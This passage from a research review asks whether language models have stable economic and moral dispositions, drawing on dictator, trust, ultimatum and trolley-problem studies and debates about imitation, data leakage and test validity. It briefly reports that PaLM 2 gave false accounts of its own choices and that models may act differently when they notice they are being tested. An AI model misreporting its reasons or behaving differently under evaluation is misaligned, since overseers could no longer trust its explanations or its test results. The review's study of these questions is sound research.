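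For reasons like these, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* recommends these tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as proof that it has a stable utility function.

### Trust or generosity

In the trust game, a player may send money because they expect some of it back or because they want the other player to have it. To separate these motives, Xie and colleagues compared the trust game with their tripled dictator game, in which the recipient cannot return anything. If players send more in the trust game, they must be sending the extra money because they expect a return.

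In the human experiment that Xie and colleagues used for comparison, people sent $6.00 of $10 in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game. The GPT-4 personas sent $6.90 and $6.30. By this measure, the prospect of a return accounts for 40% of what people sent in the trust game but only 9% of what GPT-4 sent. Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do, and the difference between its two amounts was just statistically significant (p = 0.05, one-tailed). But the size of the effect supports describing GPT-4 as mostly generous and only slightly trusting. Smaller models such as Llama 2 13B did not send more in the trust game than in the dictator game.

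The tripled dictator game also helps test the preference functions, because it changes the price of giving. If the recipient starts with nothing, a gift of $2.50 makes the payoffs equal, so the best gift under Fehr and Schmidt's function is never larger than that. Under the simple weighted sum with b = 0.5, the best choice is to send all $10, since every dollar sent adds $2 to the total. Under the square-root version with b = 0.5, the best choice is to send $7.50. GPT-4's average of $6.30 is closest to the square-root figure, and the same function and weight also yield the even split in the ordinary game. This is only a rough test, because Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 play 53 characters and explain itself first. Still, this is the kind of evidence that would support the argument, because a function that fits one game comes fairly close in another, while the alternatives are much further off.

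### How models differ

Models make different choices in some games, so their choices can help distinguish one model from another. In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 50 valid answers per game from the leading models of five companies. Most of the models split the money evenly in the dictator game, and b = 0.5 fitted all five best, so they differed little in generosity. They differed more in other games. Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, while Gemini 1.5 Pro cooperated 60% of the time. In the bomb game, GPT-4o opened 14 boxes on average and Gemini 35, while Llama and Mistral usually opened 50, the number with the highest expected payoff.

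The same study measured how much a player's apparent preferences changed from game to game, with higher scores meaning less consistency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.143 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.118, against 0.114 for the human data, which pool thousands of different people. These scores are a reason for caution, because one would expect a single agent with a settled preference to be far more consistent than a crowd. Gemini, for example, often split the money evenly as a dictator but offered $90 or more in the ultimatum game.

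Moral Machine dilemmas give a more detailed profile of a model's choices. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) presented each of four models with up to 50,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars and calculated how much each feature of a group, such as being human, raised the chance that the model spared it. By the same measure, people spare humans about 60 percentage points more often than pets.

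*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended this to 52 models. GPT-4 scored above 0.9 for favouring humans over pets and for favouring larger groups over smaller ones, so it shared the usual human priorities but held them more strongly. People are almost neutral between passengers and pedestrians (0.1), but Claude 3 Opus favoured passengers (−0.4) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured pedestrians (0.5).

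Some of these profiles changed much more than others between versions. GPT-4's barely changed between the March 2023 and January 2024 versions. GPT-3.5 began with a strong preference for sparing people who obeyed the law (0.7), but later versions lost it. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly favouring passengers (−0.7) to strongly favouring pedestrians (0.7) in a single update. So if models have such dispositions, they belong to a particular version rather than to a company or product name, and these profiles may not hold for current models.

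The profiles come from choices alone, and a model's explanation can contradict them. PaLM 2, an older Google model, slightly preferred to save the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often replied that its choice would kill fewer people, which was false. This doesn't undermine the revealed-preference argument, which never relied on explanations. But the contradiction makes the tendency harder to call a value, because a value should reflect a principle, and PaLM 2's choices went against the principle it gave.

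A model's choices can also vary with the language of the prompt. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to put 460 trolley dilemmas into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models. In most languages, Llama 3.1 70B always put humans before animals, but not in a group that included Georgian and Filipino. Translation errors may explain some of the variation.

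Rewording the dilemmas changed the answers less. Across 14 languages, two Llama 3 models gave the same answer to at least four of five paraphrases in 75.9% of cases. Coin flips would do so in 37.5% of cases, so the answers are not just random, though they still contain a good deal of noise.

### Predicting further choices

A profile only summarizes a model's past answers unless it also predicts new ones. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*. A model sees how much five receivers returned in a trust game and estimates what fraction the next one will return. A program uses the estimate to generate five new results, shows them to the model, and asks for another estimate. Five results are weak evidence, so at each step the estimate drifts towards what the model already expected. After about 20 rounds, the starting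 numbers no longer matter and the estimates reflect the model's prior, which is its expectation before it sees any evidence.

Yan and colleagues ran 270 such chains for each of 20 models. GPT-4.1's prior came closest to the human results that Johnson and Mislin pooled, in which receivers return 37% on average. The priors of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast favored lower returns. Yan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 play the receiver and used different priors to predict what it would return. Its own prior gave the most accurate predictions, with a typical error of 0.119, compared with 0.127 for the human prior and 0.161 for a prior that treats every fraction as equally likely.

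The prediction is successful, but only very slightly better than the human prior. The prompt also told the model to imagine that it was a behavioural economist and predict what other players would do. The method therefore measures the model's belief about people, which may influence how it plays but is not a tendency to repay trust.

Play in repeated games is harder to predict. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared how ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard played trust games in late 2023 and early 2024 with how 82 women had played in an earlier experiment. In a single round, the models and the women all sent about half of their points. As receivers, the models returned 23% to 32% of what they held, and the women returned 17%.

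When the game lasted six rounds with the same partner, the women returned 34% in the first round, ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, and Claude and Bard returned 17% to 21%. Claude and Bard had looked more trustworthy than people in one game, but they looked less trustworthy than the women in this close variant.

Among the women, when a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, the sender raised the next transfer by about 14 points. As senders, ChatGPT-4 and Bard barely changed their transfers in response, and Claude sent slightly less after a generous return.

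Supporters of this view can reply that a choice in a repeated game depends on reasoning about the partner as well as on preferences, so a model may have stable preferences and still plan badly. The set-up may also have affected the results. Ou and colleagues asked each chatbot to play both sides of five repeated games in one request, so it may have written out whole games at once without reacting to another player. When Mei and colleagues supplied the other player's moves in the prisoner's dilemma, every GPT-4 session that had begun by cooperating switched to defection after the other player defected. GPT-4 often returned to cooperation later, even when the other player continued to defect.

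In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) built this distinction between preferences and reasoning into their method. Their function has weights for the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and environmental damage. Other parameters account for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move, and random slips. They estimated the weights and parameters together from three games: a public goods game, a game in which the group must avert a shared risk, and one in which players draw on a common resource.

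A function fitted in one game helped to predict choices in the others, which supports the claim about prediction better than a close fit within a single game would. However, the models were playing 24 assigned personas. The consistency across games may have come from an instruction, such as to care about the environment, rather than from a disposition that the model has without such an instruction.

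Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 standard tests of social preferences, many of them simple allocation tasks like the dictator game. Preferences estimated from these tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the three games. So evidence that models have predictable preferences does not necessarily mean that the simple tests most researchers use can measure them.

### The objection from instability

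A disposition has to last across situations that share the relevant features, but many of these choices change too easily to qualify. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-4, responding to offers in the ultimatum game, usually accepted $1 when told to play as a mathematician and usually demanded $50 when told to play as a legislator. Wang and colleagues found that offering a list of amounts instead of asking an open question significantly changed 11 of 20 results. In Ou and colleagues' trust games, telling a model to be selfish or unselfish made two to two and a half times as much difference as replacing it with another company's model.

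One answer is that dispositions always depend on circumstances. An honest person may lie while acting in a play, and a model that bargains hard when told to play a legislator may still behave consistently as the ordinary assistant most users meet. On this view, results with personas show how well a model follows instructions, and its disposition is how it behaves by default.

A different answer is that the ranking of options can be stable even when the strength of the preference varies. Buchanan and Foster point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) that the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities is the one economists use for choices made with some random error. In open models, researchers can therefore read the strength of a preference directly from the scores.

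Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected options that were worse in every respect. But moving an option within the list, or adding an obviously worse one, changed how strongly the models preferred one investment to another.

Such shifts matter only when a choice is close. Suppose reordering the list takes one point off the leading option's score, at temperature 1. If that option led by 3 points, the model's chance of choosing it falls from 95% to 88%. If it led by half a point, the chance falls from 62% to 38%, which reverses the model's usual answer. Reversals in close cases are compatible with a stable ranking. These results concern financial risk, though, and may not hold for generosity or for decisions about who should die.

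If every change of wording counts as a new circumstance, a model has as many dispositions as there are prompts, and saying that it has dispositions doesn't help predict what it will choose. People who hold this view need to specify in advance which features of a prompt should matter, and then show that the model's choices stay the same when everything else changes.

### The objection from lack of consequences

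No real money or lives are at stake in these tests, so a generous answer may be insincere. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are less likely than people to answer untruthfully, because a model may have no utility function of its own and its training determines what it writes. This argument is only partly convincing, because developers train chatbots on human judgments of their answers. If the judges liked generous answers, a model may have learned to give them whether or not it would act on them.

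A better reply from supporters of this view is that a model's actions are also text. When a company lets a model handle payments, the model writes an instruction and other software carries it out. If a model tends to write "send $5" in a game, the same tendency could lead it to move $5 in an account, and that would matter to the people affected even if the model had no stake in the result.

Inferring a disposition from the game assumes that the model treats the game and real payments alike. A model that recognises the dictator game as a famous experiment may split money evenly in experiments but handle a client's funds quite differently. The inference therefore implies a prediction about choices that have consequences, which researchers can test.

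## The view that the model imitates or recalls human subjects

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including much of the published research on economic games. When a model splits $10 evenly, the choice may therefore reflect how people behave rather than the model's own disposition. This objection combines two claims that researchers can test separately. One is that the model infers from the prompt what sort of person is supposed to be playing and imitates that person, so the choice belongs to the persona. The other is that the model recalls a famous experiment and repeats the published result.

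A model that imitates human subjects should play differently when the persona changes, and it should be able to play games that nobody has played before. A model that only recalls should do best on famous games and keep giving the familiar answer even after a researcher changes the payoffs so that this answer loses money.

### Playing the person in the prompt

Economists often reason about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues their own goals rationally. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposed a counterpart called *Homo silicus*. An economist describes a person's preferences and situation in a prompt and observes what the model chooses. The aim is to learn about people rather than about the model's own preferences. Horton advises Anthropic, and all three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs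 such simulations.

In a 2026 revision of the paper, Horton and colleagues tested four models on dictator games that the economists Charness and Rabin ran with people in 2002. In one game the dictator can take 600 and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave 700. About two thirds of the human dictators took the 600. Horton and colleagues told the models that they cared only about their own payoff, the total payoff, or fairness. With few exceptions, the models made the choice that the instruction implied.

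Without a persona, the models did not play like the human subjects. Llama 3 70B leaned towards selfish choices, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned towards choices with the largest total payoff. Horton and colleagues then looked for the mixture of personas that best reproduced the human choices. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53% selfish, 37% concerned with the total payoff and 10% concerned with fairness. They used these mixtures to predict how people had played more complicated games in the same 2002 study, and the average squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without personas. So the models could follow the personas, but the researchers needed human data to set the proportions.

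The GPT-4 that Mei and colleagues tested gave exactly half every time in the dictator game, which is awkward for the idea that an unprompted model simply imitates people. Horton and colleagues point out that a model trained on millions of random numbers between 0 and 1 would produce many different numbers, not 0.5 every time. By the same reasoning, a model that imitated human dictators would sometimes give nothing and sometimes give half. A supporter of the imitation view can answer that a model given a bare prompt imitates a helpful assistant rather than a randomly chosen student, because developers train it to act as an assistant. That answer is plausible, but it means the choice depends on a character that the developers helped to create.

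In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) tested how much personas can change a single model's behavior. They wrote 15 roles for GPT-3.5, three in each of five groups. One altruistic role was "a selfless philanthropist", and one competitive role was "a ruthless equities trader". The control roles were a helpful assistant, a participant in a psychology experiment, and no description. The model played a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma in each role, with random changes to details such as capitalization and the names of the options.

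| Role | Dictator game, average generosity (0 to 1) | Prisoner's dilemma, average share of rounds in which it cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Cooperative | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Control | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Selfish | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Competitive | 0.03 | 0.34 |

The order is what one would expect from the descriptions. But the instructions also told the model to make decisions consistent with its role, so the experiment partly tests how well the model follows instructions. The same description of a selfish person also produced different behaviour in different versions of GPT-3.5. Phelps and Russell had expected selfish characters to defect whatever their partner did. The two earlier versions instead cooperated more with partners who cooperated, and only the version from November 2023 did not respond to the partner's behaviour.

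Phelps and Russell state the strongest form of the persona view. They argue that a model has no "intrinsic" character, only a range of characters that prompts can call up, and that hidden text at the start of the conversation usually produces the familiar helpful assistant. But prompts can't be the whole explanation. Horton and colleagues gave models from different companies the same prompt and found that each model was fairly consistent but Llama was more selfish than the others, a difference that must come from the models.

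### Identities and predictions

A prompt can tell a model who a person is rather than what the person wants. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) gave models random identities that included age, sex, education, income, occupation and personality type. Ten models each played 10,000 dictator games in these roles. Ma dropped every game in which the model miscalculated the payoffs, which removed about 4% of GPT-4o's games and 95% of a small Qwen model's.

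Most of the models gave either nothing or half. Ma then checked whether 14 factors changed giving in the direction that studies of people have found. Only 12 could match, because human studies disagree about income and sampling temperature has no human equivalent. Llama 3.1 405B matched on ten and GPT-4o on two. Like people, GPT-4o gave more when it would meet the recipient afterwards and less when it could also take money. Its assigned age, sex, education, marital status, income and personality type made no statistically significant difference.

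GPT-4o therefore follows a stated preference almost perfectly but does not reliably infer one from a biography. Ma suggests developers' efforts to remove stereotypes may be one reason. If so, training a model not to assume that women give more than men makes it worse at imitating people, and researchers who want a substitute for human subjects can't fix that by adding details to the persona.

Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, asked GPT-4 to predict people's choices instead of making its own. They gave it the instructions from 108 dictator-game experiments in 12 countries and asked how 1,000 people would divide the money. In the 94 standard games, GPT-4 predicted that people would give 42.4% on average, but the actual average was 30.6%. It correctly predicted peaks at giving nothing, half and everything.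 However, it overestimated the share of people who gave everything (22% predicted, 9% actual) and underestimated the share who kept everything (22% predicted, 35% actual).

In games where dictators could also take money, GPT-4 correctly predicted that fewer people would give. But it predicted an average gift of 17.6%, whereas people took 16.7% on average.

These errors are evidence against simple recall. Engel's average of 28% is one of the best-known figures in this literature, and a model that repeated it would have been much more accurate. Capraro and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was no more accurate on frequently cited studies, or on those published before its training data ended, than on others, though their modest sample could have missed a small effect.

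GPT-4's predictions also complicate the imitation view. It predicted that about a fifth of people would keep everything, but it never did so itself in Mei and colleagues' games. Its choices were therefore not random draws from the choices it predicted for people.

### The argument from leaked data

Contamination means that a test, or published results about it, was in a model's training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that contamination can make experiments on models impossible to interpret. They criticized a study of the naming game, in which pairs of players choose a word and earn points if their words match. People who play it repeatedly with changing partners eventually settle on a shared word, and so did groups of language models in the study. The study's researchers concluded that the models had formed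 a convention spontaneously.

Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory. Most models recognised a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice. They also identified the strategy of repeating a word that has just worked, and many correctly predicted that the players would converge. The models might therefore have been reproducing a result they had already learned.

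The argument is about what evidence can show, and it applies equally to the dictator game. Bayes' rule says how far an observation should shift belief between two explanations:

odds after = odds before × P(answer | disposition) / P(answer | recall).

If a fair-minded model and a model that recalls the literature are equally likely to split the money evenly, an even split doesn't change the odds between the two explanations, and neither do 1,000 even splits. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need a situation in which they predict different answers.

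One way to look for such a situation is to disguise the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if the options are colours and nothing in the prompt hints at game theory, a model is less likely to recognise the dilemma and may play more like an ordinary person. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that new labels are enough, because the payoffs still make the game recognisable. They would prefer a completely new game or full control over the training data.

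Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the naming-game study, answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that recognising a game does not show that a model recalled its move. A model could learn from the literature that groups converge on a word, but not which word they will choose. In their experiments, a small group of players who stuck to a different word could also overturn an established convention, which would not happen if the others were following a remembered script.

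That is a good defence of the naming game, but a weaker defence of games with a famous typical answer. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede this about the ultimatum game. In informal tests in early 2024, most models' explanations attributed their choices to existing research. Such explanations are weak evidence, as PaLM 2's false explanations of its driving choices showed, but here they support the general argument.

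Horton and colleagues reply instead that some memorised knowledge can be applied to new problems. A poor economics student memorises that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma and gives that answer even when the payoffs change. A good student also relies on what they have read, but they have memorised what an equilibrium is and can find one in a game they have never seen.

Some evidence suggests that models can predict human behavior without recalling published results. *General Social Agents*, by Manning and Horton (2025), generated 883,320 new games and tested predictions of people's first moves in 1,500 of them. Models with instructions based on economic theory, chosen using human data from a few related games, predicted these moves better than both standard game theory and the same kind of model without such instructions. Nobody had published results for these games, so the models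 could not have recalled them.

Horton and colleagues report a second case, about risk. People tend to overvalue a small chance of winning money and undervalue a large one. The economist Ryan Oprea offered people the average amount in 100 boxes instead of the amount in one box drawn at random. If ten boxes held $25 and the rest were empty, they were certain to receive $2.50, but they misjudged the value of this offer in much the same way. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly gave the correct value. When told that they were very bad at maths, they made the same errors as people, both with and without risk. Horton and colleagues looked for a published finding that the models could have copied and found none that fitted, so imitation explains the errors better than recall does.

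### When the remembered answer stops paying

Bin Tareaf's 2026 study of twelve models is the most direct test so far of recall in these games. It introduced SILICA, a set of tests with four versions of each game. The first is the standard one, the second has a new cover story, and the third also changes the numbers. The fourth changes the payoffs so that the result familiar from human experiments is no longer the profitable one.

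In the fourth version of the ultimatum game, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting an offer. Anyone who wants as many points as possible should therefore refuse every offer below 40. In the standard game, people are usually said to refuse offers below about a third of the total. The two rules agree about most offers:

| Offer out of 100 | Points for rejecting | Choice that earns most | Remembered human rule |
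|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | Reject | Reject |
| 33 | 40 | Reject | Accept |
| 37 | 40 | Reject | Accept |
| 40 | 40 | Either | Accept |
| 45 | 40 | Accept | Accept |

Only the offers of 33 and 37 distinguish a model that calculates from one that relies on memory. At first each model received only its own offers, so seven of the nine models never faced an offer in this range. Bin Tareaf therefore added the fixed schedule of nine offers. A model's threshold is the highest offer it regularly refuses, and the correct threshold on this schedule is 37.

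One of the twelve models, R1-Distill, chose the right threshold. This small model, which learned to reason from a larger one's output, refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Two other models raised their thresholds, but not to the right level; one of them went from 25 to 33. Two lowered theirs, although rejecting had become more profitable, and three kept theirs the same. Three others had no clear threshold in the new version.

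The remaining model, Qwen3-32B, is the best candidate for recall. It had no threshold in the standard game, but when rejecting an offer earned 40 points, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted offers of 33 and 37, earning 7 and 3 points less than if it had rejected them. Bin Tareaf concludes that it had memorised the human boundary. That may be right, but a model that took the new payoff into account and miscalculated could also have rejected offers only up to 30.

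Most of the failures do not look like recall, because a model that refuses or accepts almost everything follows neither the payoffs nor the human pattern. Bin Tareaf argues that a model shows something like a preference about outcomes only if it has a threshold and shifts it to match the payoffs. By that standard, eleven of the twelve models showed none in this game.

The standard is slightly too strict, because it assumes that a responder wants points for itself. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, accepting gives the pair 100 points and rejecting gives them 40, so a player who cares about the total should accept everything. Such a player would also cooperate in every round of the prisoner's dilemma and put all its points into the common pot, as Qwen3-8B did. However, an instruction to reason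 step by step before answering cut its cooperation by 99 percentage points. A habit of choosing the agreeable option explains that drop better than a stable concern for the total.

The prisoner's dilemma showed a clearer trace of human experiments. People often defect in the last round, when their partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better, even in the last round. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Remembering or imitating how people play explains this pattern, while selfishness and generosity do not.

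However, researchers can easily mistake other effects for recall. In the naming game, part of what looked like recall was an effect of list order. In five models, each of the first twenty pairs chose the same word, as though the players already knew the outcome, but that word was always the first on the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each player the words in a different order, the groups still agreed, though they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50.

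Bin Tareaf also tested recognition by asking each model, outside the game, whether it could name the experiment. Recognition did not predict any of the behaviour. This weakens Barrie and Törnberg's use of such questions, since a model can name a game without following its script. It does not rule out contamination, because a model may also follow a pattern it can't name, and twelve models are too few to reveal a modest relationship between recognition and behaviour. Recognition may also matter if models behave differently when they notice that they are being tested.

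Sometimes the order of the actions, rather than memory or a persona, was the main cause of a model's choices. Swapping the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, with every word and payoff unchanged, reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40. Such effects were the exception. Changes of presentation made a significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes of content. But a researcher who had tested Qwen3-14B with only one order would have attributed its cooperation to a disposition or to human data and missed the main cause.

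### How far the results reach

Bin Tareaf worked alone and tested open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and no leading closed models. He calls the finding about reasoning exploratory, and it rests on R1-Distill, which completed only some of the tests. He switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode, so their poor thresholds may show how they answer without reasoning first. A stronger model that does reason first could well reject 37 points without difficulty.

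Studies of stronger models address related questions, but not whether the models recall their choices or calculate them from the payoffs. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a persona that wanted to maximise its payoff. Changing only the layout of the persona's description shifted cooperation by 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another leading model's cooperation by only 1 point. Large models can therefore be sensitive to presentation too, but not all of them are. Ye and colleagues did not test a game in which the payoffs favoured a different choice from the remembered one, so their experiment cannot show whether GPT-5.2 recalls or calculates.

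*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) also reports that people and models play standard games differently, and that the difference persists across model generations and ways of prompting. A model that faithfully copied human subjects would probably not show this difference, though a model could still be imitating people badly.

### Whether imitation rules out a disposition

A learned tendency can still be a disposition. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note that economics students reach the predicted outcome of coordination games more often than other people, and call this a human form of data leakage. The students still have this disposition even though they learned it from a textbook.

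Shallow recall rules out a disposition to be generous. A model that gives away half of $10 only because it recognises the dictator game cannot use the remembered answer when someone asks it to divide a bonus between two employees.

Unlike recall, imitation could give a model a disposition. If developers train a model to play a particular assistant, and that assistant divides bonuses, credit and game money fairly under many wordings, the model is disposed to be fair whenever it plays that assistant. Whether the fairness belongs to the model or to the character matters little to someone whose money the model handles, as long as the character stays the same.

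The argument is weakest in assuming that the model's character stays the same. Adding a sentence that described a ruthless trader reduced GPT-3.5's generosity from 0.18 to almost zero, and companies often put such sentences in system prompts. People also behave differently at work and at home, but an employer cannot replace someone's character by editing one line of their instructions. Claims about a model's generosity should therefore name the persona as well as the model.

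## The view that human tests must be validated anew for models

Suppose a model gave away half of the money under every wording, layout and persona. Most of the doubts raised so far would disappear, but some psychologists and machine-learning researchers would still refuse to call the result a measurement of generosity. They reason as follows:

1. Researchers calibrate a psychological test on a population, such as English-speaking adults, and its scores have an established meaning only there.
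2. A score measures an attribute only if whoever takes the test has that attribute, and only if differences in the attribute cause differences in the score.
3. Nobody has shown that language models meet these conditions for tests designed for people.

On this view, a test can give the same score every time and still measure nothing of interest. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving human tests to chatbots with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero would not mean that the robot had died. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, uses the example of a clinical thermometer whose scale stops at about 107°F. In boiling water it gives that top reading every time, which reveals little about the water.

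### What a score means and what an experiment shows

Lin's review combines two traditions of thinking about validity. The psychometric tradition, from educational and psychological testing, deals with what a score means. The causal-inference tradition, from experimental research, deals with whether the experimenter's change produced the result and whether it would do so elsewhere. Lin argues that studies of models need both, because the same output often serves as both a measurement and the result of an experiment. Say a researcher tells a model that the recipient is poor, and the model's gift rises from $5 to $7. Calling this compassion assumes that the gift measures concern for the recipient, and that the mention of poverty caused the rise rather than the extra length of the prompt.

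Psychometricians recognise five sources of evidence about what a score means. Applied to a model playing the dictator game, they would look roughly like this:

| Source of evidence | What researchers would need to show |
|---|---|
| Content | The tasks cover many situations that call for generosity, not only splits of $10 |
| Response processes | The gift comes from something like weighing the recipient's interests, not from recognising a famous game |
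| Internal structure | Gifts in different versions of the game go together, as they would if one tendency lay behind them |
| Relations to other variables | Models that give more in the game also act more generously in other tasks |
| Consequences | Relying on the score does not lead to harmful decisions, such as trusting the wrong model with payments |

Lin finds that studies of models often lack evidence that their tests are valid, and instead rely on face validity, the impression that a test measures the right thing.

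How much evidence researchers need depends on what they claim. Someone who uses a model to sort survey answers only has to check that it sorts them accurately and consistently. Someone who calls a model generous has to show that the score measures generosity. Someone who substitutes a model for people also has to show that it reproduces human results when the wording or the population changes. The demand for new validation therefore hardly applies to a plain description, such as "GPT-4 gave $50 of $100 in this game with this prompt".

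Lin's review leaves open the possibility that psychological terms can apply to models, and recommends "computational analogs", concepts that keep a term's role in a theory but fit the way models work. In people, for instance, generosity involves giving up something one wants, but a model may not want anything. A possible analog is a tendency to direct resources to outsiders at the expense of the user the model is working for. Researchers could test for this tendency without first settling whether a model can want anything.

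### When the same answer means different things

Sühr and colleagues state the worry about populations mathematically. Let X be the answer to question i and ξ the attribute that the question is supposed to measure. Then

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i,

where α is the usual answer of someone with ξ = 0, λ is how strongly the attribute moves the answer, and ε is noise. A test has measurement invariance if respondents with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

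Suppose people's answers on a five-point scale follow 3 + 0.8ξ and models' answers follow 4 + 0.1ξ, where ξ is the attribute being measured, relative to the average. An answer of 4 then puts a person 1.25 points above average but a model exactly at the average. Comparing the raw answers would be a mistake, even if each respondent answered consistently over time. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack a personality, but researchers can check whether the same equation fits both people's and models' answers. If it doesn't, either the test is flawed or the attribute works differently in the two groups. The same problem can arise between two models, so even ranking chatbots by generosity requires assuming that the game measures the same thing in each.

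Proponents of this view also object that models can often resemble people too easily. In one large human sample, average scores for the main personality traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model that answers 4 to everything will score close to that range. Many questionnaires include reversed items, for which the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. If half the items are reversed, half of the model's answers count as 4 and half as 2, so it averages 3. An even split in the dictator game matches people just as easily, because half is both a very common human gift and the middle of the range.

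The premise about calibration fits questionnaires better than economic games. Psychologists choose questionnaire items partly because people's answers to them are correlated. Choices in a game are supposed to be meaningful because of the payoffs, since whoever hands over $5 has $5 less, but this works only if the player cares about losing the money. The demand for validation is therefore reasonable, although List's experiment, which let players take money, showed that the dictator game doesn't meet it in people either.

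### Good answers and good reasons

Haas and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind and Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, made a related argument about moral judgment in *Nature* in 2026. According to the university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), they distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the risk they identify as a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

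A model that approves of diverting the trolley but rejects pushing the man gives the usual human answers. It might do so because pushing the man would use his body to stop the trolley, or because it has often read "footbridge" next to "wrong". To find out which, researchers would have to write unfamiliar cases and change one feature at a time, some relevant and some irrelevant. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, while the day of the week should make no difference.

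Moral competence also matters in practice because nobody can test a model in every situation where it will be used. If its good answers depend on the relevant reasons, it should also do well in untested cases. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

Researchers have rarely looked for evidence that these tests are valid for models. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated models' moral abilities. All but one collected verdicts, and 52 compared them with reference answers, such as the judgments of paid online workers. Artificial dilemmas were used in 37 papers and established psychological tests in seven. Only 28 papers checked whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Models had to give reasons in 33, but no paper investigated whether those reasons had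 produced the verdict. A model's stated reasons can be false, as PaLM 2's account of its driving choices was.

Snoswell and colleagues object mainly to what they call moral packaging. Almost every paper gave models a short story from which the writer had already removed everything irrelevant. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. Trolley problems are an extreme case, since they mention little besides the people, the track and the switch. This lack of detail is a fault only when someone treats the verdicts as evidence of competence. The objection has experimental support from *Discerning What Matters*, in which Kilov, Hendy and colleagues hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details and found that several models were worse than people at finding them.

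Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that some of this pessimism has gone too far, although Lazar also co-wrote the survey and the study with hidden facts. They re-examined a benchmark in which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. The free-form answers of three leading models scored 68% to 72% against these lists. When asked to write such lists themselves, the models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, so the original scores had understated what the models could notice.

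The result is weaker evidence of how well models reason, because Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points. Either it is nearly as good at moral analysis as the leading models or listing considerations is an easy task. The leading models' lists also contained many points that the philosophers had left out, and a longer list will tend to cover more of someone else's points. A model can also name every consideration in a dilemma without giving any of them weight when it acts.

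Some researchers now design tests for models from the start. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes changing morally irrelevant details of a story and checking whether a model still names the same moral features. This requires no list of correct answers. But a model that named the same features for every story would pass, so researchers also need to test changes that should affect which features it names.

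### Separating trait from bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested the argument statistically. They gave 56 models 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from a personality questionnaire and 24 from a set of questionnaires and tasks about risk. They compared the models' results with those of 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk.

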